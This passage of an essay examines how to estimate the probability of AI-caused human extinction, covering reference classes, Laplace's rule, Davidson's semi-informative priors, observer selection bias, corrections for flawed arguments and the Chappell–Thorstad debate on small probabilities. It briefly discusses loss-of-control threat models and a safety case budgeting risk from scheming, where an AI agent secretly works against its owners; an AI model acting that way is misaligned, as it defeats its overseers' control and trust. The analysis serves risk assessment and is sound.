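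The most alarming comparison class is the arrival of a more capable species. North America lost about 70% of its genera of large mammals around the time people spread across it, though a changing climate probably contributed. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) adds that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. Many human societies that encountered stronger ones lost their land and self-government, and infectious disease killed a large share of their people, but most did not vanish completely. These cases suggest a high risk of losing control and a lower risk of extinction.

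We design AI systems, train them to be helpful and test them before release, which mammoths could not do with the humans who hunted them. That is a big difference in our favour. But AI could also copy itself a million times in a week, unlike a band of human hunters, and that difference counts against us.

Natural extinctions give the lowest usable base rate. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, higher estimates from fossils put mammal extinctions at about 1.8 per million species-years, or about 0.02% per century for one species. Those species died out from causes such as asteroids, changing climates and competitors, so the rate doesn't include any risk from AI.

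The rates in these classes range from nearly zero to more than half. Averaging them doesn't help much. If someone gives 10% of the weight to a class with a rate of 50%, and the rest to a class with a rate of 0.02%, the average is about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from the first class. The 10% weight is a judgement about how closely advanced AI resembles the arrival of humans, which is what people were already arguing about.

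The record of our own species shows that a cleverer newcomer can wipe out others without intending to, though we can't use it to work out the percentage chance that AI will do so. Narayanan and Kapoor go slightly too far when they say we can learn nothing from comparisons of this kind about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

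Taking what psychologists call the outside view means ignoring the details of a case and relying on statistics from similar ones. There is good evidence for doing this in some settings. In an experiment Yudkowsky describes, people who had made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Students who expected to hand in essays ten days early handed them in one day early, as they remembered doing the last time.

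Yudkowsky thinks past cases are a good guide to a new essay because there are plenty of them and they resemble it about as closely as they resemble each other, like balls from "the same barrel". He thinks neither condition holds for self-improving AI, so people propose rival classes, an exchange he calls "reference class tennis". Taw's class of failed prophecies implies that nothing will happen. Hanson used the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky himself would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which imply that anyone who expects business as usual will be badly wrong. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to claim afterwards that they chose the right class.

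He objects mainly to people who name a comparison class and then treat further argument as a sign of bias. Hanson replied in the comments that he had kept debating long after making his extrapolation, so it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the conversation. He also argued that the real issue is how well grounded each side's concepts are, and that "intelligence" and "self-improving" need a track record too. I think both are right. A long causal story about an AI that improves itself can go wrong at every step, but three earlier jumps in growth are a very small sample.

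Hanson himself ran into this problem when the discussion turned to meeting aliens. He said the obvious comparison was past contact between societies. Yudkowsky asked why not instead extrapolate the trend toward more peaceful contact and expect extremely peaceful aliens.

By 2021 people were using "outside view" to mean many other things. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists some of them, including extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and finding an idea too weird. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a comparison class at all. Calling a hunch an outside view gave it credibility that the method had earned on problems like homework. He recommended dropping the term and saying what one had done instead, for example "I'm deferring to the markets" or "that was a wild guess". He would call a comparison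 with few cases and loose similarities an analogy.

A reviewer of the post later objected that a term can be worth keeping even if people misuse it, and that it would be enough to ask what someone means by it. Kokotajlo called this more moderate approach sensible but stood by his own. The two approaches differ little in practice for claims about an AI catastrophe. Someone who says that a catastrophe is very unlikely "on the outside view" should be able to list the cases they counted, and if they can't, they are giving a hunch rather than a base rate.

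### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace's rule gives a probability for an event that has never happened. It treats each period as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n periods without the event,

chance in the next period = 1 / (n + 2)

One way to understand the rule is to imagine one success and one failure before the n real observations. The chance of success is then the share of successes among all n + 2 observations.

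Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2026, that makes 70 years without human-level AI, so the rule gives a chance of 1/72, or about 1.4%, that it arrives in the next year. The chance over the next m periods is m / (n + m + 1), which gives 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years.

The answer depends heavily on the year the count starts. In the table, 1800 roughly marks the industrial revolution, and 2000 is about when computers as powerful as a brain may have become affordable.

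| Counting from | Unit of time | Failures by 2026 | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | Year | 226 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1956 | Decade | 7 | n/a | 11% |
| 1956 | Year | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1956 | Month | 840 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2000 | Year | 26 | 3.6% | 27% |

Whether a trial lasts a month, a year or a decade hardly matters after 70 years of failures, but it mattered a lot at the start. In 1956, before any failures, the rule would have given a 99% chance of human-level AI within ten years with monthly trials, 91% with one-year trials and 83% with two-year trials. All of these are absurdly high for a new and very ambitious research project.

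Because ideas come from work, someone might also count each year of work by one researcher as a trial, instead of using a length of time. If the next decade will see as much AI research as the previous 70 years combined, the rule gives a chance of about 50% for that decade instead of 12%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, traces the trouble to the rule's starting point. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so the only reason for doubt is the record of failures since. Davidson instead chooses a first-trial probability of 1/N using common sense and past technologies. In the simplest version of his framework,

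chance in the next trial after n failures = 1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. Davidson's preferred N, with trials of one year, is 300. After 70 failures, this gives a probability of success in the next year of 1/370, or about 0.27%. The starting date now matters much less. Counting from 1800 gives 0.19% and counting from 2000 gives 0.31%, less than a twofold difference, compared with a factor of eight under Laplace's rule. The problem with units also goes away, because a forecaster can decide that the project had, say, a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years, then work out the matching probability for a month or a year.

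The estimate is still uncertain because it depends on the choice of N. Davidson thinks anything from 100 to 1,000 is reasonable, which puts the chance of success in the next year between 0.59% and 0.09%. He drew on four comparison classes, one of which was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 such advances, with a median completion time of 75 years. In his framework, the chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 trials, so that list alone would suggest an N of about 76, below his preferred range. But the list leaves out unfinished projects, so a higher N seems sensible. Davidson calls all his arguments from these classes fairly weak.

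He also ran versions that counted increases in total research or computing power as trials. Both were growing fast, so many trials would fall in the next few years, and the estimates rose by a factor of two to four. Overall, he put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the framework, objected that AI research never had a clear "first trial", so the probability of success on that trial means nothing. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real, because they are just a convenient way to describe what matters, which is how probability is spread over the time or effort the project will take.

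A bigger limitation is that the framework leaves out, by design, how close AI has come to human level. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its short-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were nowhere near that level. Capabilities have risen since then, and as of late 2026 the same omission probably makes the forecasts too low. The framework was meant as a prior, so anyone who started from it should have updated on the five years of evidence since. It also estimates only when such AI will arrive, not how likely it is to do harm.

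### What human survival can show

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, which is evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low. If that risk is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this formula to rule out high values of μ. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, humans would have had only about one chance in a million of lasting this long. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. These limits cover every natural cause, including those nobody has thought of.

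The limit that humanity's long survival places on natural risk does not apply to new technology. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long even if the risk were 2.8% per year. The survival record therefore allows a risk from nuclear weapons thousands of times larger than the natural risk. Nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence. The chance of surviving zero years is 1 at any level of risk, so the likelihood ratio between any two levels is also 1, and "we've always survived before" is no evidence about that danger in particular.

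A base rate drawn from our own past can understate even natural risks, because nobody observes their own extinction. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers always find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets are destroyed young. Suppose a huge disaster strikes half of all planets, and observers later appear on only a tenth of those but on every planet that was spared. Out of 100 planets, 5 that had a disaster and 50 that did not would then have observers. Only about 9% of the planets with observers would have a disaster in their past, although the true rate is 50%.

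Disasters can help observers to appear, as well as prevent them from appearing. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) gives the example of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have caused the kind of mass extinction that led to humans.

This bias is limited for the 200,000-year record. If the risk had been very high, the few species that survived long enough to study their own past would mostly have developed quickly and had a short history, but ours is long. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model, the correction never raises the bounds by more than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science almost certainly could not have arisen much sooner than it did. They find that implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000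 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoid the bias by looking at other planets and at how late Earth formed. They conclude that a cosmic disaster sterilises a planet like ours at most about once in a billion years. This limit also covers one new technology, the particle accelerator, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. The risk that an accelerator destroys the Earth is therefore below one in a trillion per year. The same reasoning would work for AI only if superintelligences had long existed in nature.

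### The record of claims that AI cannot do something

People who expect a great deal from AI have a base rate of their own, because machines have often done things that sceptics said they never would. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, and Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong in 1997.

Two results in late 2026 make this record look much more impressive. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed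 it with several checking programs the next day. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the model constructed shapes that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

After this, the fame of an open problem and the number of experts who have failed to solve it are weak reasons to think AI can't. But AI did not produce the Riemann proof alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Both results are also in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. They should greatly raise our confidence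 that AI can settle another famous conjecture, but raise our confidence that it can run a country or build a weapon in secret by much less.

Forecasters have also overestimated how quickly AI would progress. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast came true nearly 30 years late. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them.

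Such stories are hard to turn into a rate because people remember the failures that suit them. If sceptics make 1,000 claims that AI will not do some particular thing within a year, and 900 turn out to be right, the 100 mistakes will make news, but correct claims, such as that AI will not settle whether P equals NP, will go unreported. Someone who knows only the famous cases will conclude that sceptics are always wrong, when they were wrong a tenth of the time. A sceptic who counts only the failed promises about AI will wrongly conclude that such promises always fail.

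The wording of the claims adds to the distortion, because "AI will never do this" can be proved wrong on any day but can't be proved right, so every such claim that has been settled was wrong. Claims with a deadline are fairer because they can be proved either right or wrong. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. A computer did beat him in 1989, so the same claim without a deadline would have been wrong.

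A useful base rate would need a list of dated claims that somebody wrote down before knowing the results, and it would apply only to similar claims. For example, the proven claim that no program can solve the halting problem does not belong in the same class as the guess that computers lack the imagination for chess.

### Are such probabilities any use to governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI, because there is no good comparison class for it. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, by deducing it from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust their judgement. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no adequate theory. For large asteroids, by contrast, scientists can estimate the risk by observing thousands of small impacts and using physics to extrapolate.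 Forecasters of extinction from AI can therefore appeal only to judgement, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more.

They also argue that a good track record would not help, because scoring cannot show that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule to show reliably which is better. This difficulty encourages high estimates, as does the infinite penalty under the same rule for giving a probability of zero to an event that then happens.

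A few hundred well-chosen questions can expose a forecaster who exaggerates small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. The forecaster should expect about three of them to happen. Almost certainly none will, and if the forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The harder problem is that none of those questions would be much like extinction from AI, so a forecaster who does well on them might still be wrong about it.

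Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy conclusion on legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think governments should choose policies that do some good whatever the risk is, and should reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect would probably increase the risk.

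In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable, since others can see who tends to be right about AI progress, and complements tools such as scenario planning. This is a good defence of forecasting in general. It works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if it happened, although forecasters can still be tested on developments that would have to come first.

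A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a stronger point, that forecasts too unreliable to support restrictions are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. The commenter adds that if policies should do good even when the risk is negligible, they should also do good when it is high. The essay already offers a reply, which is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for peacetime lawmaking, but it only determines who must prove their case when the risk is unknown, and it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

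Another reader noticed that both sides lack a natural baseline for the risk from AI. For an asteroid, the baseline is what would happen if people did nothing. But without people there would be no AI, and companies already work on making AI controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. A figure of 5% could mean the risk if companies carry on as they are, or the risk after governments have responded. Two forecasters who give different numbers may be assuming different responses, and a government can't use either number until it knows which response the forecaster assumed.

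## From "cannot be ruled out" to a probability

When no base rate is convincing, people often say instead that nobody can rule a catastrophe out. This is usually true, but it means only that a catastrophe is consistent with everything we know, so its probability isn't zero. The probability could still be almost anything. Nobody can rule out that a ten-sided die will land on 7, or that a particular ticket will win a lottery with a billion tickets, yet the first is a hundred million times as likely as the second.

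### Why every possibility can't have 1%

Nobody can consistently give everything that might happen a small but significant probability, such as 1%. Suppose someone asks what the world's population will be in 2100, to the nearest million. We can't exclude any figure between 4 billion and 14 billion, so there are about 10,000 possible answers, and only one can be right. At 1% each, their probabilities would add up to 10,000%, but the total can't exceed 100%. Their average probability therefore can't exceed 0.01%, even though nobody has evidence against most of them.

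Scenarios that can happen together may each have a probability of 1%, but the chance that at least one happens can be much higher. Someone who gives 1% to each of 200 independent disasters this century, because they can't rule any out, has to accept an 87% chance that at least one will happen (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

A claim can have a higher probability if it covers more possibilities. "Between 8 and 11 billion" covers 3,000 of the possible answers about population, and may well be more likely than not. "AI causes human extinction this century" is also fairly broad, because many chains of events would make it true. "AI causes human extinction in 2041 with a virus made in a rented laboratory" covers very few of those chains, so its probability must be much lower, although the detail makes it easier to imagine.

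Counting scenarios doesn't give the right probability either. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander (2023) imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Someone lists 100 things the aliens might do, one of which is to kill everyone, and concludes that the danger is only 1%. Adding another 100 scenarios, all peaceful, would halve that estimate without any new evidence. This method wrongly treats every item as equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a scenario in which their religion requires them to hand out gingerbread on a fixed schedule.

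### What a figure of 5% may mean

Surveys of AI researchers often produce a low round number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses one such survey for comparison, in which 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

A commenter on Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) suspected that people use 5% to mean "can't rule it out", and asked why they choose 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000. Sempere was mainly objecting to much higher estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, but the comment extends the complaint to people who think of themselves as moderate.

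The suspicion is plausible, because anyone who answers in whole percentages cannot pick a number between zero and 1%. Someone who thinks the risk is real but very remote may then give a number thousands of times too high. But a round figure can also be honest rounding, since nobody can tell a 4% risk of this kind from a 6% one.

You can find out which by asking how the person got the number. Suppose they give an 80% chance to superintelligence arriving this century, a 25% chance to people losing control of it if it does, and a 25% chance to extinction if that happens. The result is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 5%, and others can dispute each part. If they would also have said 5% for the next ten years, they probably haven't estimated anything.

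Agreement on a round number isn't much evidence that the number is right. When researchers asked 241 language models the same question, the answers were much closer together than the humans' answers, with a mean of 10.2% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which include a lot of human argument about this risk, so their answers aren't 241 independent estimates.

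### Reasoning from ignorance

Alexander's essay is a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw the changes that would follow, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that we should go ahead with AI. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a situation will be fine because we know nothing about it.

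Alexander compares Cowen's inference to one made at the start of the Covid pandemic, when some doctors told people to relax because there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't, either. Alexander also expected things to turn out all right, putting the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, but he objected to how Cowen reached that conclusion.

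Cowen's better argument is that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything still fits together, so people who argue about an unpredictable future for long enough tend to become gloomy. If he is right, persuasive stories about doom would exist whether or not doom was likely, so their existence should hardly change anyone's credence. This removes a reason for a high estimate but doesn't justify a low one.

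The opposite mistake is to argue that because nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, it would probably kill us. This conclusion needs a further premise about what the unknown outcomes are like. For example, humans can live only within a narrow range of temperatures and need suitable air and food, so most large changes to the planet that took no account of us would be fatal. Adding this premise makes it a proper argument, because people can look for evidence on how large the changes would be and how little the system would care about us.

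Ignorance doesn't imply a probability of 50% either, though Alexander recommends that figure for anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" Answering 50% seems harmless there, but for a question about the world, the probability you get depends on how you divide up the possibilities.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If neither happened, powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four to fail. Someone with no idea how likely each one is might give each an even chance of failing, which makes the probability of doom (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. The same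 person could instead have given even chances to "doom" and "no doom" and said 50%. If they had started with a list of ten ways to survive, they would have said about 0.1%.

Multiplying also assumes that each even chance still holds after the other safeguards have failed. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone who is indifferent in this way, doom is more likely than it first appears, because of how the layers of protection are related. In the extreme case, whatever defeats one layer defeats all of them, and the probability of doom returns to 50%. But if the list leaves out ways to survive, the calculated probability is too high. Grossi adds that uncertainty about which options and outcomes exist affects any such estimate.

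### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Doubt is more useful when applied to a particular argument. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) ask what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader wants to know how likely the catastrophe is overall, but the report gives only its probability if the report's argument is sound.

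Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. X can happen either with the argument sound or with it unsound. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

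where P(X|A) means the probability of X given that A is true. Suppose the report looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, they still think that the catastrophe is unlikely, and put that at one in a thousand as well. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so reducing its figure to one in a trillion would still leave the total at about one in a million.

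Serious flaws are probably more common than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though staff have strong reasons to be careful. These figures are only rough guides, since many errors don't undermine a paper's conclusion and many serious ones never lead to a retraction.

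"Probing the Improbable" suggests looking for flaws separately in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric.

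The formula also applies to claims about AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It claims, among other things, that the probability of harm without human malice is below 1 in 20,000. Half of this limit is for mistakes and half is for scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works against its owners. Suppose a reviewer estimates a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the argument and a 1% chance of harm if there is one. The probability of harm from such a flaw alone is then 1 in 10,000, twice the limit. To support the claim, the company would have to show that a flaw is less than 1% likely, or that other safeguards would still prevent harm.

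### The collider

Ord and colleagues tried their method on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the physics laboratory CERN started up near Geneva in 2008. Some people feared that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts how the reasons for thinking the Large Hadron Collider safe changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make black holes. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, this one could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would quickly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, which no experiment had confirmed. The next year a respected physicist questioned whether Hawking radiation existed. CERN then commissioned further work, which led to a much more thorough paper in 2008.

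That paper gave three arguments that such black holes would not threaten the Earth. Several theories imply that they would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably also be unable to lose their electric charge in the way that a dangerous one would have to. If they could lose it, any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. They were not fully independent, though, since the same two physicists made all of them. All five members of CERN's safety group also came from its own theory division.

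Ord and colleagues then asked how confident people would need to be that the experiment was safe. Suppose, for illustration, that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With a world population of about 6.5 billion, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and that the safety report should not be the final word.

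They could point to a real flaw in the safety case for an earlier American collider, which for five years relied on a safety report that overlooked the observer bias Tegmark and Bostrom later corrected. One influential analysis for that collider took about 30 steps to reach a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

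But this history also suggests that the chance of disaster given a flaw can be very small. The report was flawed, but Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was tiny too, and as far as anyone can tell the collider was safe. A black hole disaster at CERN would have required black holes to form, fail to evaporate and grow quickly, yet leave the visible stars intact. Someone could reasonably put the probability of all that well below 0.15%, but they would have to defend the figure with physics, not just cite the safety report again.

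Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't somehow end the world. They see no plausible mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

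### The same doubt applied to doom

Doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate, but it lowers a very high one. Among the published estimates in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Yann LeCun's is 0%, Geoffrey Hinton's is about 50% and Yudkowsky's is almost 100%. Suppose someone hears an argument that puts the chance of doom at 95%. They think it has an even chance of being sound, and would say 5% without it. Then

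P(X) = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.50

The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Argument | Probability it claims | Chance that it is sound | Probability if it is not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report | 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 0.1% | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Doom | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Doom, bolder claim | 99.9% | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| Doom, lower risk otherwise | 95% | 50% | 0.1% | 48% |
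| Doom, less trusted argument | 95% | 10% | 5% | 14% |

The chance that the doom argument is sound matters most. Raising the probability it claims from 95% to 99.9% makes almost no difference. A long argument can be less reliable than it feels. If it has ten steps, and each has a 93% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the whole argument has slightly less than an even chance of being right.

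The probability "if it is not sound" is whatever the person would believe without the argument, perhaps from a base rate. Refuting an argument for doom shows only that this argument fails, because there may be other routes to the same outcome. If the 95% already includes its author's doubts about each step, a reader who lowers it for the same doubts will count them twice and end up with too low a probability.

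### One credible model

This kind of doubt can't easily bring the risk close to zero. A reader who gives the 95% argument only a 2% chance of being sound must still accept a probability of at least 1.9%. Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) draws on Ord and colleagues to make a similar point about expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

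Suppose someone assigns 99% probability to a model in which a project saves 10 lives, and 1% to a model in which it saves a million. The expected number of lives saved is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,010. Nearly all of that comes from the model that is probably wrong. Chappell concludes that a single credible model with very high stakes makes the expected stakes high, however many other models imply low ones. Anyone arguing that the stakes are low has to show that the high-stakes models are vanishingly improbable. He allows an exception where another possibility has the opposite stakes and cancels the first one out, as with the pencil.

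Chappell was partly criticising the philosopher David Thorstad, who had written that the "time of perils" hypothesis is probably false. The hypothesis says that the risk of human extinction is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. It matters to longtermists, who think that our effects on the far future are especially important, because humanity will not have a long future if the risk stays high. Chappell replied that a hypothesis that is "probably false" can easily have a probability of 1%, and that 1% would be enough. He later used the name "best model fallacy" for the mistake of deciding which model is most likely to be true and then working out the expected value from that model alone.

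### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad answered on his blog, Reflective Altruism, in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). The gambit is to give a doubtful claim a probability such as 1% without offering much new evidence, then argue that the stakes are high enough for even that probability to matter.

Thorstad first objects that people can name endless high-stakes possibilities. Pascal's Wager recommends belief in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward, but there might also be a god who punishes believers, or who punishes all believers except those named Carol. He adds a "time of carols" hypothesis, in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Naming more of these possibilities doesn't help. The only useful response is to compare how plausible they are, which takes evidence.

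Thorstad also argues that very low probabilities are normal for detailed claims about the future, since most of them exclude one another. The versions of the time of perils that imply enormous value claim that extinction risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and stays that low for a million years or longer. He doesn't find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability anything like 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

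Finally, each use of the gambit weakens the case further. Suppose a project seems a million times better than the alternatives. If its case depends on a claim with a probability of 1%, the advantage falls to 10,000 times. With a second such claim it falls to 100 times, and with a third it disappears. This reasoning applies when the case needs all of the claims to be true. If they are alternative routes to the same result, each additional claim makes that result more likely.

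### Whose prior is the default?

In the comments, Chappell protested that he had never argued for a probability of 1%. He had used the number to explain expected value to anyone who already found the hypothesis credible. He agreed that the time of carols deserves no attention, and thought his exception for cancelling possibilities already covered it. But he rejected the idea that his opponent's prior should stand until somebody produced an extensive argument against it. People disagree from the start about what is implausible, and anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to give them a reason.

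Thorstad replied that he had called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" so that readers could decide how improbable the hypothesis was. He thought his arguments did not justify a particular probability, and that academic readers would object if he gave one. Chappell answered that the earlier paper still gave the impression that a hypothesis could be set aside because it was probably false, when the important question was whether its probability was negligible.

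Another commenter pointed out to Chappell that a small chance of a huge benefit *can* dominate an expected value, but whether it does depends on everything else in the sum. For example, a bell curve centred on zero includes very large positive values, but its average is still zero. Chappell accepted that other possibilities might outweigh the chance of a huge benefit, and defended his rule as a heuristic for people who can't list every outcome.

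A low probability can also sound overconfident or modest depending on the question. One reader compared someone who gives the time of perils a 10% chance with someone who gives it 10⁻²⁰. The second person seems absurdly sure, but the first may have to say that extinction in some distant century is almost impossible, which sounds just as bold. The reader later withdrew this objection because the risk could fall gradually, in proportion to 1/N in the Nth century, and the expected length of the future would still be infinite.

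But the expected total grows very slowly toward that infinity. If the risk in century N is 1/(N + 1), the chance of surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1), and the first million centuries together add only about 13 centuries to the expected total. This modest assumption doesn't make the future enormous unless risk falls faster or later centuries are worth far more than early ones.

Chappell is right that showing a catastrophe to be unlikely isn't enough to dismiss it, but as Thorstad says, nobody can get to 1% just by noting that it isn't impossible. Thorstad's point about detailed claims applies less to human extinction from AI this century, which is a broader claim than the time of perils and doesn't require anything to stay true for a million years. People have also given reasons to expect extinction from AI that they could not give for the time of carols, but those reasons have to support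 whatever probability someone chooses.

In a discussion under *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a sceptic argued that any given decade has well under a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, since there are so many decades in which it might arrive. Chappell replied that a decade with extraordinary progress and worried experts should get a larger share of the probability. He suggested asking whether the present would count among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthroughs in computer science before superintelligence. The results in mathematics later in 2026 made it even harder to answer no.

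Another participant estimated the chance of human-level AI in the coming decade. They started with a 25% chance over the next century, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, then cut this to a fifth to allow for sceptics' doubts, leaving 0.5%. The inputs are rough guesses, and the 25% in particular needs defending, but a critic can say which one is wrong and how much correcting it would change the answer.

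## Deciding what to do about a risk that has not been ruled out

Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% can justify doing something about it without raising that estimate. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, gives the example of Kayla, who has a cough that is very likely an allergy but might be Covid. She stays away from her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there. She believes she is probably giving up something important for nothing, but she may well be right to stay home.

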